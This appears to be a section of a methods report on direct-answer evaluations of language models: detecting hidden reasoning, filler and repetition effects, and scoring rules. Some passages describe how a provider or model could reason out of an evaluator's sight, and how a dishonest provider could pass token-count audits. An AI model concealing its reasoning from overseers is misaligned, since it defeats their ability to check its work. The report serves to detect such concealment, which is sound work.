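Some services show that a model reasoned without letting the caller read the full reasoning. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models as returning a summary while charging for the full text. Other services return an encrypted block, which the caller can send back in a later turn but can't read.

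For the pen problem, a summary that mentions 96 proves that the model reasoned. A vague summary shows that the model probably reasoned, but not how much, because the provider decides what the summary includes. The length of an encrypted block is an even rougher guide to the amount of reasoning, since encryption and encoding add length. If the response contains neither a summary nor an encrypted block, the evaluator learns almost nothing, because services can omit both even when the model has reasoned.

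Response time is the only one of these signals that doesn't come from the provider's own reporting. A model generates tokens one after another, so a longer output takes longer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) inferred the number of output tokens from the response time, then used that number to guess private details such as the language of a translation. Over the internet, this attack succeeded 74.7% of the time on GPT-4o. Timing therefore carries information even through a remote service, but inferences from it are often wrong.

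At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, the 207 missing tokens would add about two seconds, which an evaluator could notice. The short working for the pen problem would add at most a quarter of a second, which ordinary variation in network and server load could easily hide in a single reply. Comparing averages over many replies can reveal much smaller delays. If response times have a standard deviation of half a second, the difference between the averages of two sets of 100 replies has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.07 seconds, so a delay of a quarter of a second would stand out.

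The best comparison is between easy and hard questions with prompts and answers of equal length. A direct answer takes the same number of forward passes for both, whereas hidden reasoning usually gets longer as problems get harder. The evaluator should mix the two kinds of question in random order so that server load affects both equally. Measuring time per token instead is unlikely to help. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for output length, time per token contributed little to their reasoning score, and dropping it raised the score in all four of their GSM8K runs.

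Their score compares a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when told to reason and when told not to, using features such as the uncertainty of each token. This is different from measuring hidden reasoning in this report's sense, and they warn that a positive score doesn't prove that an unseen reasoning trace exists. Some of the features require access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't calculate the full score for a closed model.

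### Audits of hidden token counts

Researchers have built audits to check a provider's hidden token count, mostly to protect customers from overcharging. The evaluator of a direct-answer test worries instead that the provider reports too few reasoning tokens or none.

In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to its hidden reasoning without revealing it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and its block into a numerical fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, where a single short code at the top depends on every entry below, and hands over that code. When a user doubts a bill, the auditor requests a few fingerprints and recomputes the top code from them. The two codes won't match if the provider has changed anything since.

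This stops a provider from just reporting a larger token count, but the provider could still pad the tree with fake tokens. CoIn therefore uses small neural networks to check whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the final answer. It caught 94.7% of padded replies on average when there were three fake tokens for every real one, and 40.1% when there was one fake token for every ten real ones. It also raises false alarms. The network that compares blocks with answers accepted only 87.9% of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning contains detours.

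CoIn can't detect reasoning that the provider doesn't report. If a provider claims zero reasoning tokens, it has nothing to commit to and the auditor has nothing to sample. CoIn also works only if the provider cooperates.

Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, needs less cooperation from the provider, which supplies some example data for training but doesn't have to take part in each audit. PALACE trains a language model to read a question and its answer and estimate how many reasoning tokens came between them. On maths, the best version came within 33% of the true count for 63.81% of items. Its maths data came from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning traces were typically thousands of tokens long, so the example's 207 tokens would be unusually short for it.

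Even a more accurate PALACE wouldn't show whether the model reasoned. Its estimate of how much reasoning a problem normally takes is based on the assumption that the model did reason. Given the pen problem and only the answer "66", it would produce an estimate whether or not the model had reasoned.

Hoque and colleagues tested CoIn, PALACE and a third audit that uses statistics on reasoning text the user can see. A dishonest provider could overcharge and still pass all three, because each relies on evidence that the provider produces or can influence. The researchers conclude that reliable counts would need evidence outside the provider's control. They discuss possible solutions, such as secure hardware that certifies the computation, cryptographic proofs that the model ran as claimed, and a third party that runs the model again, but have not built them.

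For now, an evaluator largely has to trust the count that a closed service reports. Nothing in the audits suggests that providers conceal reasoning in direct-answer tests, but the audits couldn't detect it if a provider did.

### Problems that one pass should not solve

The evaluator can check for hidden reasoning without relying on the usage record by mixing in control problems that the model should be able to solve with written steps but not without them. If the model solves them while supposedly answering at once, it may be reasoning out of sight.

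He and colleagues explain why such problems should exist. One pass has a limited number of layers, so it can do only so many operations in sequence, but many long problems don't need a long sequence. To add 50 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, because the order doesn't matter. He and colleagues call a task serial if, once the inputs are long enough, no fixed-depth computation can solve all of it, however wide the network is. The task's ceiling is the best accuracy a fixed-depth computation can reach.

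Their main example is a sequence of rotations. An object can have 60 orientations, each step turns it in a specified way, and the question asks for its final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't help. For long sequences, the ceiling is the random-guessing rate of 1/60, or about 1.7%.

They trained small networks on this task. With a chain that recorded the orientation after every step, the networks were right every time on sequences of up to 128 steps. When they replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Accuracy stayed at the guessing rate when the chain recorded only every second orientation or fewer.

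Networks trained without a chain of thought handled short sequences but failed on longer ones. A network with 2 layers could follow about 8 steps, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. These networks were built for a single task, so a general model with many more layers won't necessarily follow more steps. Still, the results suggest that accuracy on a control set should be good up to some length and then collapse.

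He and colleagues also put the rotation problem into words and gave it to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with 200 problems at each length from 4 to 16 steps. With no chain of thought, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% at any length. When it could write its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on 4-step problems but only 29% on 8-step ones.

The second result makes this problem a poor control for models of that strength, because a control can't reveal reasoning if the model fails it even with reasoning. A reasoning chain also helped only from about 512 tokens onwards, so if a service allowed the model 207 hidden tokens, the model would probably fail these controls while still reasoning through every problem like the pen one.

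Ordinary benchmark questions make poor controls for the opposite reason. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning chains of three R1 distillations and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model remained the most accurate. A model with no usable chain can thus answer about a third of that benchmark correctly, so a correct answer to any one question is weak evidence of hidden reasoning.

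Erasing the chain lowers accuracy because the model loses the chain's content. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 0.333 when it kept the first half of its chain, and that half already stated the answer for 0.383 of the problems. A model with a hidden chain may therefore only need to copy the result into its visible reply, which makes the reply look like a direct answer.

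### Building a control set from arithmetic

Arithmetic chains are easier to make than rotation problems, and models can solve them with far fewer tokens. A program can lengthen the two-step pen problem by having the shop triple its stock, sell 17 pens, and so on, with random numbers each time. The evaluator should generate the numbers just before the test, so the model can't have seen the problems in training.

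He and colleagues' proof doesn't cover chains made only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, because these have shortcuts. If the shop triples its 66 pens and buys 5 more, the total is

$$(12 \times 8 - 30) \times 3 + 5 = 12 \times 8 \times 3 - 30 \times 3 + 5 = 203$$

A network could compute the products on the right in parallel and then add them, but models may not find such shortcuts in practice. He and colleagues' rotation experiments included another task that a shallow computation can solve perfectly, yet their trained networks got only a quarter of the long sequences right without a chain.

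A rule that depends on the current value makes shortcuts harder to find, for example "if the number of pens is odd, the shop buys 7 more, and if it is even, it sells half". The model then has to compute the running total before it can determine which operation comes next.

A workable procedure has these steps:

1. Generate about 50 problems at each of several lengths, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Keep the answers between 0 and 999 and spread them widely, and discard any problem in which changing an early number doesn't change the answer.
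2. Run the target model with thinking on. It should solve nearly all of them. Lengths that it fails even with thinking on are useless as controls.
3. Run an open-weight model with verified settings, meaning an empty thinking block, a prefilled answer box and digits-only decoding. This shows how accuracy falls with length when nobody can have reasoned out of sight.
4. Mix the problems into the real test in the same format, and run the target under the no-reasoning condition.

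The one-step problems should be easy for every model. If the target fails them, the prompt or the scoring program is probably at fault.

An evaluator can choose the comparison problems with a screening rule from Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They force a model to answer immediately five times, and count a problem as needing reasoning if at least four of the answers are wrong. But a problem that the model gets right 40% of the time still passes with probability $0.6^5 + 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4$, or about 34%. The evaluator should therefore measure the open model's accuracy on the selected problems again with fresh samples, rather than assume it is close to zero.

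The table shows invented results, in percent, for two target models.

| Steps | Open model, no reasoning | Targets, thinking on | Target A, thinking off | Target B, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | 99 | 62 | 99 |
| 8 | 3 | 98 | 9 | 97 |
| 16 | 1 | 96 | 1 | 95 |

Target A looks like a somewhat stronger model that answers directly. Target B's direct-answer score is close to its thinking-on score at every length, which is what hidden reasoning would produce.

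A service may also reason on only some requests. If it reasoned on a fifth of them, its control score would be 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 3, or 22%, using the eight-step figures above for the thinking-on and open models. That is 11 correct answers out of 50, where the open model would get one or two. The evaluator can check whether the correct replies took longer or used more tokens than the wrong ones, as they should if the model reasoned to get them.

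### When a stronger model passes

Passing the control problems doesn't prove hidden reasoning, because the target may do more latent computation than the open model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) provide a real example in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models 1,000 arithmetic problems with 5 to 7 nested operations and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. They put ten examples with bare answers first in the prompt and disabled reasoning through OpenRouter.

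| Model | 5 to 7 operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |

On the nested problems, GPT-5.5 is 38 points ahead of the next model and 77 ahead of GPT-5.2. If these had been control problems, it would have failed the check badly. GPT-5.5 may be that much better at silent arithmetic, or some replies may have contained reasoning that the setting didn't stop, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Baherwani and colleagues caution that they couldn't control each provider's set-up, and that results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 may be less comparable because those services don't accept a prefill.

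The multiplication scores show that tasks that look hard to a person may make poor controls. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through OpenRouter and 90.6% when the researchers ran it locally, a gap that may come from differences in how the model was run. Even the lower score shows that an open model can do most of these multiplications without written steps, so GPT-5.5's 98.5% on them isn't suspicious by itself. Qwen models also get seven or eight forward passes to write each of these answers.

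Training can also greatly extend latent computation. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports training ordinary transformers on a path-finding task until they took at least five times as many unwritten steps as the models in an earlier study. The open model's collapse at eight steps therefore does not establish a limit for closed models.

Control sets also go out of date. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written reasoning. That length doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An evaluator who reuses last year's controls on this year's models should therefore expect more passes even if no model reasons in secret.

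How much a pass should raise suspicion depends on how likely the model was to pass honestly. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of hidden reasoning by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden reasoning})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no hidden reasoning})}$$

If a model passes 95% of the time when it reasons and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a pass multiplies the odds that it reasoned by 19. A new model of unknown strength might pass 50% of the time without reasoning, and the factor is then only 1.9. The open model gives a reasonable estimate of the pass rate without reasoning only if the two models are of similar strength.

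Token counts and response times matter most in doubtful cases. If GPT-5.5 billed 210 tokens for each three-token answer, and more for problems with more steps, hidden reasoning would be the obvious explanation. If it billed 3 tokens and took the same time on one-step and eight-step problems, latent computation would be much more likely. An evaluator who can't get either measurement should report the result as an unverified direct-answer score.

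## Filler text and repeated questions

A direct-answer score can rise even when a model writes no reasoning. Filler text, in this case a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition problems by six points. Repeating the question has a similar effect. Ordinary prompts often contain text that could work the same way, such as two sentences about the answer format after the question.

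### Why empty text can help

A network runs every token of its input through all its layers, and at each layer, each position can use what earlier positions have computed so far. If the prompt ends right after the question, only a few positions come late enough to use the whole question. Adding twenty filler dots creates twenty more such positions, and the position that produces the answer can use what they compute.

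Filler text helps most when a problem has parts that the network can compute in parallel. If the pen problem asked for the total stock of three shops, a separate dot could hold each shop's product, and the answer position would only have to add them.

Dots still add no layers between question and answer, which is why filler did nothing for He and colleagues' rotation problems.

The evaluator can put filler, such as dots, in the prompt, where the network processes it together with the question, or the model can write the filler itself, one forward pass per token. The computation is nearly the same either way, since each dot the model writes only adds another dot to its input. But a model that writes its own filler can also write something else, or vary the number of dots in a way that carries information.

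### From trained dots to untrained models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that models can learn to use filler. They trained small four-layer models from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model has to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. At each filler dot, the model can add one pair of entries, and a later layer can check whether a third entry brings every digit to zero.

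On lists of 12 entries, models that answered immediately got 66% right, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. Models with filler got 100%. On an easier puzzle about pairs, the best models scored 78.7% with no intermediate text, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought. The filler in that puzzle was the question's numbers, repeated with dots between them.

The models learned this only when half of their training examples showed written steps that don't depend on one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler sequences alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. Training on ordinary chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, failed to transfer to filler in eight of nine runs. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, had gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues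 expected integer addition to be too simple in structure for large models to benefit from filler.

Results from newer models contradict that expectation. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt tested about 20 models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Before each question, the models saw ten example problems with answers but no working. The table gives accuracy on the competition problems with the plain prompt, with five copies of the problem, and with a count to 300 as filler.

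| Model | Plain | Five copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |

The gains were larger on arithmetic, where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. The kind of filler hardly mattered for that model, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum on the competition problems.

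The extra words in the prompt might have encouraged the model rather than given it room to compute. After a reader raised this, Greenblatt tested a prompt that announced filler but didn't include any, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as with the plain prompt. Supplying the filler without announcing it gave 50.4%, and calling it "distractor tokens" gave 51.1%, so for this model the gain came from the filler tokens themselves.

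### What happens at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their task most like a maths test defines a chain of variables. For example, one variable is 50, a second is twice the first minus 21, and the question asks for twice the second minus 29. The model has to work out 100, 79 and 158 to reach the answer, 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31.1% to 61.0%.

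Without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention went directly to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4% at the same layer, and the answer position attended instead to the dots, which had attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues could decode the intermediate values from the model's activations at the dots. The values appeared in the same order across the layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. This fits the idea that filler lets the model do more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps.

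They also replaced the stored activations at the filler positions with those from a matching problem with a different middle value. The model then changed its answer in 34.7% of cases, but gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. So the model uses what it computes at the dots, but the swap disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it.

Filler before the question gave no gain on any of these tasks, as expected if the extra positions help only when they can use information from the question.

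Kimi K2.5, a hybrid model that Brauer and colleagues ran with an empty thinking block, also wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when the instructions and examples called for it. On those attempts, its accuracy on the chained definitions rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Leaving out the other 29% of attempts may bias these figures, but prefilled filler produced a similar gain, from 31% to 46%.

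### Repeating the question

Repetition adds positions too, but it probably also helps in another way. The computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it, so the computation at "12 boxes of 8 pens" can't use the 30 returned pens or the final question. In a second copy of the problem, the computation at every token can use the whole first copy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason repetition helps, and notes that a second copy doubles the memory the model needs for the prompt.

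Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared sending each prompt once with sending it twice in a row. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on benchmarks that included GSM8K and MATH, and asked the models not to reason. Counting only differences with a p-value below 0.1, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened them in none. If repetition had no effect, about seven comparisons would have passed that threshold by chance, split between improvements and declines.

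Repeating the prompt helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question. Repetition lets the model process the options again after it has seen the question. When the models could think step by step, repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons and lost one.

Leviathan and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about direct answers on open-ended maths than on multiple choice. They plot the length of the replies but don't report how often models complied, and an instruction alone often fails to stop models from writing out their working. Greenblatt also notes that they don't appear to have forced immediate answers. In his own runs, which are closer to a no-reasoning condition, adding only a second copy of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 46.2% to 55.1%.

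Leviathan and colleagues found no benefit from padding the prompt with dots to the same length as a repeated prompt, probably because the models they tested in February and March 2025 were older. GPT-4o gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's runs either. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three reading and factual benchmarks. Those tasks involve looking up facts more than combining them, so they need less of the computation that extra positions could provide.

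### Gains that may not be extra computation

Some of the gain from filler doesn't come from computation on the problem. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, and the gain on multiplication without solved examples remained. Those tokens had no access to the question, so they must have helped some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

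Filler can also change what kind of reply a model writes. On multiplication, lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and wrote long replies. A list of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, but rose to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem. The cause of the drop isn't clear. Filler may have made the model reason more often, and Redwood Research has marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong whenever it reasoned.

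It is also unclear which models benefit most. In Greenblatt's results, the most capable models gain and weak ones don't. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, report the opposite for open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They scored answer-letter probabilities on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so the models could not write out steps. SmolLM2-1.7B gained up to 12.4 points, while the largest model gained a fraction of a point.

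Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that small models need the extra capacity, but the pattern comes mostly from that one model. With spaces as filler, the next smallest, Gemma-3-4B, lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B gained about 2. A model that scores only 41% on four-option questions may be gaining from a better fit to the format rather than better reasoning. Jang and colleagues also ran GSM8K and MATH problems, but those prompts included written solutions, so the results don't measure direct-answer performance.

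Baherwani and colleagues report their largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy on nested arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with counting filler. This result is also among their least certain. The model had no prefill, so it presumably had to write the filler itself, and they warn that its results may reflect selection effects.

Their margins of error suggest how strong the selection was. For most models, the margin matches one standard error over 1,000 replies. The margin on the 91.7% is 3.1 points, and since

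$$\sqrt{\frac{0.917 \times 0.083}{80}} \approx 0.031$$

that score would rest on only about 80 replies. By the same sum, the 61.7% would rest on about 400. If the model followed the format mainly on easier problems, the 30-point gain is partly a difference between two sets of questions.

### Filler under the three definitions

| Text between the question and the answer | No visible step | Answer only | Single pass |
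|---|---|---|---|
| Filler or a repeated question in the prompt | meets it | meets it | meets it if the answer is one token |
| Filler in a prefill | meets it | meets it, if the evaluator's own words don't count | meets it if the answer is one token |
| Filler that the model writes | meets it | breaks it | breaks it |
| The question, restated by the model | meets it | breaks it | breaks it |

Filler in the prompt meets even the strictest definition of a no-reasoning condition, because none of the definitions limits how much text the model reads between the question and the answer. Filler can add ten points or more to a score, so an evaluator who reports a "single pass" test has to describe the prompt as well.

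### Laying out the prompt

Even a small amount of filler text can raise scores. Counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's score by 4 points on the competition problems and by 10 on arithmetic. A couple of sentences of formatting instructions can be that long, and they may also work as filler, since lorem ipsum does. A model that opens with "Sure, here is the answer to your question about the pens" also gets extra token positions before the answer.

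The safest layout puts every instruction before the question and only a short cue, such as "Answer:", after it. The cue should come last. Accuracy fell sharply when Jang and colleagues put filler after "Answer:", probably because the models continued the filler instead of answering. Solved examples should use the same layout as the test questions.

**Comparing models.** Every model should get the same text in the same order. On the competition problems, Sonnet 4.5 beats Sonnet 4 by about 5 points when both get the plain prompt. If Sonnet 4 got five copies of the problem and Sonnet 4.5 got one, they would score about the same, at 35.3% and 35.1%.

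Filler can't be made exactly equal across models, because their tokenisers differ. For Brauer and colleagues' models, each number in a counting sequence takes two tokens and a dot takes one, so "50 items of filler" can mean 100 positions or 50. Chat templates also add markers, and some models need an empty thinking block. The evaluator should keep the words identical and report, for each open model, how many tokens fall between the end of the question and the answer. Comparisons within one model, such as Lan and colleagues' original and altered questions, are much safer, because both versions have the same layout.

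Filler is still worth testing in a separate, labeled condition. The plain score measures what a model can do with the question alone. Adding filler brings the score closer to the most the model can do without written steps, which is what matters to someone worried about opaque reasoning. Reporting only the filler score would make the result hard to compare with other evaluations.

The evaluator should choose the type and length of filler on questions outside the test, because the best of many fillers can look helpful by chance. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types. If none of them helped and each comparison had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best would still show an average gain of about 2.7 points. Longer filler doesn't always help more. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.5% on arithmetic when the filler counted to 100 and 39.2% when it counted to 1,000. In Jang and colleagues' tests,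 adding 2,048 spaces cut Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score from 82.5% to 45.9%.

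## Turning the responses into a score and a report

Some replies will probably break the no-reasoning condition, however carefully the evaluator writes the prompt. The evaluator can count these replies as wrong, drop them, ask the question again, or score them like any other reply. For one model on one benchmark, this choice can move the score from under 1% to 96%.

### Limits from two published rates

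Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B answered 44.4% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly and gave a bare answer to 93.2%. The other 6.8%, about 90 replies, broke the rule. Lei and colleagues publish the two rates separately, which doesn't show how many of those 90 replies were correct. Depending on whether all or none of them were, the share of questions answered correctly with a bare answer is between 37.6% and 44.4%.

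Counting the 90 violations as wrong would lower the score by 6.8 points, from 44.4% to 37.6%, if all of them had correct answers, and would leave it at 44.4% if none did.

In general, let $S$ be the published accuracy and $c$ the answer-only rate. The strict score $B$, which counts every violation as wrong, must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; S + c - 1) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(S,\, c)$$

and dividing $B$ by $c$ gives the accuracy among bare answers. The table applies this to two models on GSM8K under the strict instruction.

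| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,319 | 1,000 |
| Correct, with violations scored as usual | 44.4% | 96.2% |
| Answer-only rate | 93.2% | 0.5% |
| Strict score | 37.6 to 44.4% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Accuracy among bare answers | 40.3 to 47.6% | 0 to 100% |

The 90 Qwen3-32B replies include any without a readable answer, because the answer-only check requires one. Those replies had already scored zero, so the true strict score is probably a little above 37.6%. An evaluator with the raw replies doesn't need these limits and can count the correct bare answers instead.

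### What each treatment does to the score

**Counting violations as wrong** gives a lower bound on direct-answer accuracy, as it does for models whose thinking can't be turned off, and that bound can be far below the true accuracy. Qwen3-235B scores at most 0.5% this way, but it got about 41% of open-ended maths questions right when a prefill made it answer first.

Scoring violations as usual gives an upper limit on direct-answer accuracy, as long as written steps seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one. That assumption is safe for school-level maths but less safe for replies that hit a token limit.

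**Dropping violations** makes the test easier, because models violate the instruction more often on harder maths questions. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to 68.3% of MMLU's elementary maths questions and 37.4% of its high-school maths questions. Qwen3-32B complied on 99.7% and 75.6%. The need to calculate seems to matter more than difficulty alone, since Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to all 1,534 professional law questions, although it got only 46.2% of them right.

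Suppose an evaluator pools those two maths subjects, which have 648 questions between them, 42% from high school. Dropping violations would leave about 359 questions for Qwen3-4B, 28% from high school, and about 581 for Qwen3-32B, 35% from high school. Qwen3-4B, which broke the rule more often, would then be scored on an easier set of questions.

The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reports that one judge declined to answer a quarter of the items in one task while another, given identical prompts, declined none. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered, so the prompt affects which items are counted in a score based only on answered items. The study therefore gives worst-case bounds alongside that score. In a no-reasoning test, a prompt that gets bare answers only on easy questions would look best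 if the evaluator dropped the rest.

Retrying at a temperature above zero gets bare answers to more questions, and it works well if the model usually complies. If the chance of a bare answer is 0.5% per attempt, as for Qwen3-235B, five attempts would produce one for only about 2.5% of questions. The evaluator should retry only when a reply breaks the rule, not when the answer is wrong, and should publish the number of attempts. The score then comes from sampled replies, so the evaluator shouldn't compare it with another model's score at temperature zero.

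For most studies, the strict score should be the main result, with the ordinary score and the answer-only rate beside it. If the strict and ordinary scores differ by more than a few points, changing the set-up is better than arguing about how to score responses that contain reasoning. A prefill or a digits-only rule prevents most of these responses.

### Reading the answer out of the reply

*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small open models on maths, sorts each response into one of four classes: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (the model wrote something, but the scoring program found no usable answer) and hard failure (a crash, a timeout or no output). Both kinds of failure count as incorrect when calculating accuracy. This scheme suits a direct-answer test if each response also gets a separate label for whether it broke the no-reasoning condition, since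 a correct response may have broken it and a response that followed it may contain no usable answer.

Many extraction programs check several patterns to find a number. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that looks for a number after four hash marks, then in a box, then after "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number. It left fewer than 0.1% of replies unreadable.

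That last rule is risky when the evaluator wants bare answers. If the reply to the pen problem is "66, which is 30 fewer than 96", the program takes 96 and marks a correct answer wrong. If a token limit cuts off the model's working at "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30", the program takes 30. If the working reaches "= 66", the program takes 66 and scores the violation as a correct direct answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes the same risk, but its manual check of every item found no such errors.

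A direct-answer test doesn't need to search the reply for an answer. The scoring program should accept an answer box that contains only a number, or a reply that is only a number, and send everything else to a person. When a reply contains several answers, the last one counts, except after a prefill, where the first box counts.

The share of unreadable answers can differ widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 47.4% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MMLU-Pro, and on 1.3% of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Comparing those two models by pattern matching would mostly measure differences in formatting.

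Reading the failures by hand helps, but reading only the failures biases the score upwards. *GEMS* (2026) inspected every GSM8K reply that its program had marked wrong and restored credit where the program had missed a clearly formatted right answer. This check can only raise the score, so the evaluator should also read a sample of the replies marked correct to look for wrong answers that the program accepted.

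**Equivalent forms.** Comparing answers as strings marks "0.5" wrong when the key has "1/2". Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as open numeric ones and tested Qwen3-32B on them under the strict instruction. It scored 40.4% when answers were compared by numeric value and 38.0% when they were compared as strings, even with commas and outer formatting removed. For algebraic answers, the evaluator can use Math-Verify, which converts the model's answer and the key to symbolic expressions and compares them.

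A language model is a less reliable grader for this job. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a study of maths tutoring, the grading model misgraded 6.3% of responses, sometimes because it treated 2/4 and 0.5 as different.

Number formats also vary by language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely used extraction program that always treats a full stop as a decimal point, so the German "1.319", which means 1,319, becomes a little over one. Whole-number answers below 1,000 avoid nearly all of these problems.

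**Truncation.** A reply that stops at the token limit almost always contained extra text, so the evaluator should label it a violation as well as a wrong answer. Most services report why a reply ended, which is more reliable than guessing from the text. The limit should be high enough for a full solution to finish, so that the evaluator can see what the model was doing. Lei and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens. For the three largest models whose thinking they could switch off fully, truncation affected at most 0.35% of replies to any type of question, either with thinking off or under the strict instruction.

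### Sampling error and paired tests

A score on 1,319 questions is also uncertain because a different 1,319 similar questions would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language-model evaluations. For a score $S$ on $n$ separate questions, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

The sampling margin at 44.4% on 1,319 questions is about 2.7 points either way. Adding the margins to the limits for Qwen3-32B's strict score widens its range from 37.6–44.4% to about 35–47%. More questions would shrink the margins, but the gap between the limits would narrow only if the model broke the no-reasoning rule less often or someone published the raw counts.

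The formula works badly for rates near 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval is better for a rate such as five bare answers in 1,000, where it gives 0.2 to 1.2%. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical scanners, uses the Wilson interval for every proportion.

Comparisons between two conditions usually use the same questions, for example with and without filler, and a paired test takes advantage of that. Suppose a model answers 200 questions under both prompts and gets these invented results:

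| | Correct without filler | Wrong without filler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with filler | 74 | 24 |
| Wrong with filler | 8 | 94 |

The scores are 49% with filler and 41% without. The 168 questions with the same result under both prompts don't show which prompt is better. Only the 32 that changed do. Call the two kinds of change $b$ = 24 and $c$ = 8. If filler made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test, as *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) sets it out, comes to

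$$p = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[X \le \min(b,c)]\}, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(b+c,\, 0.5)$$

Here $p$ is 0.007, which is strong evidence that filler helped. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.11, and the evaluator would probably conclude that the result was noise.

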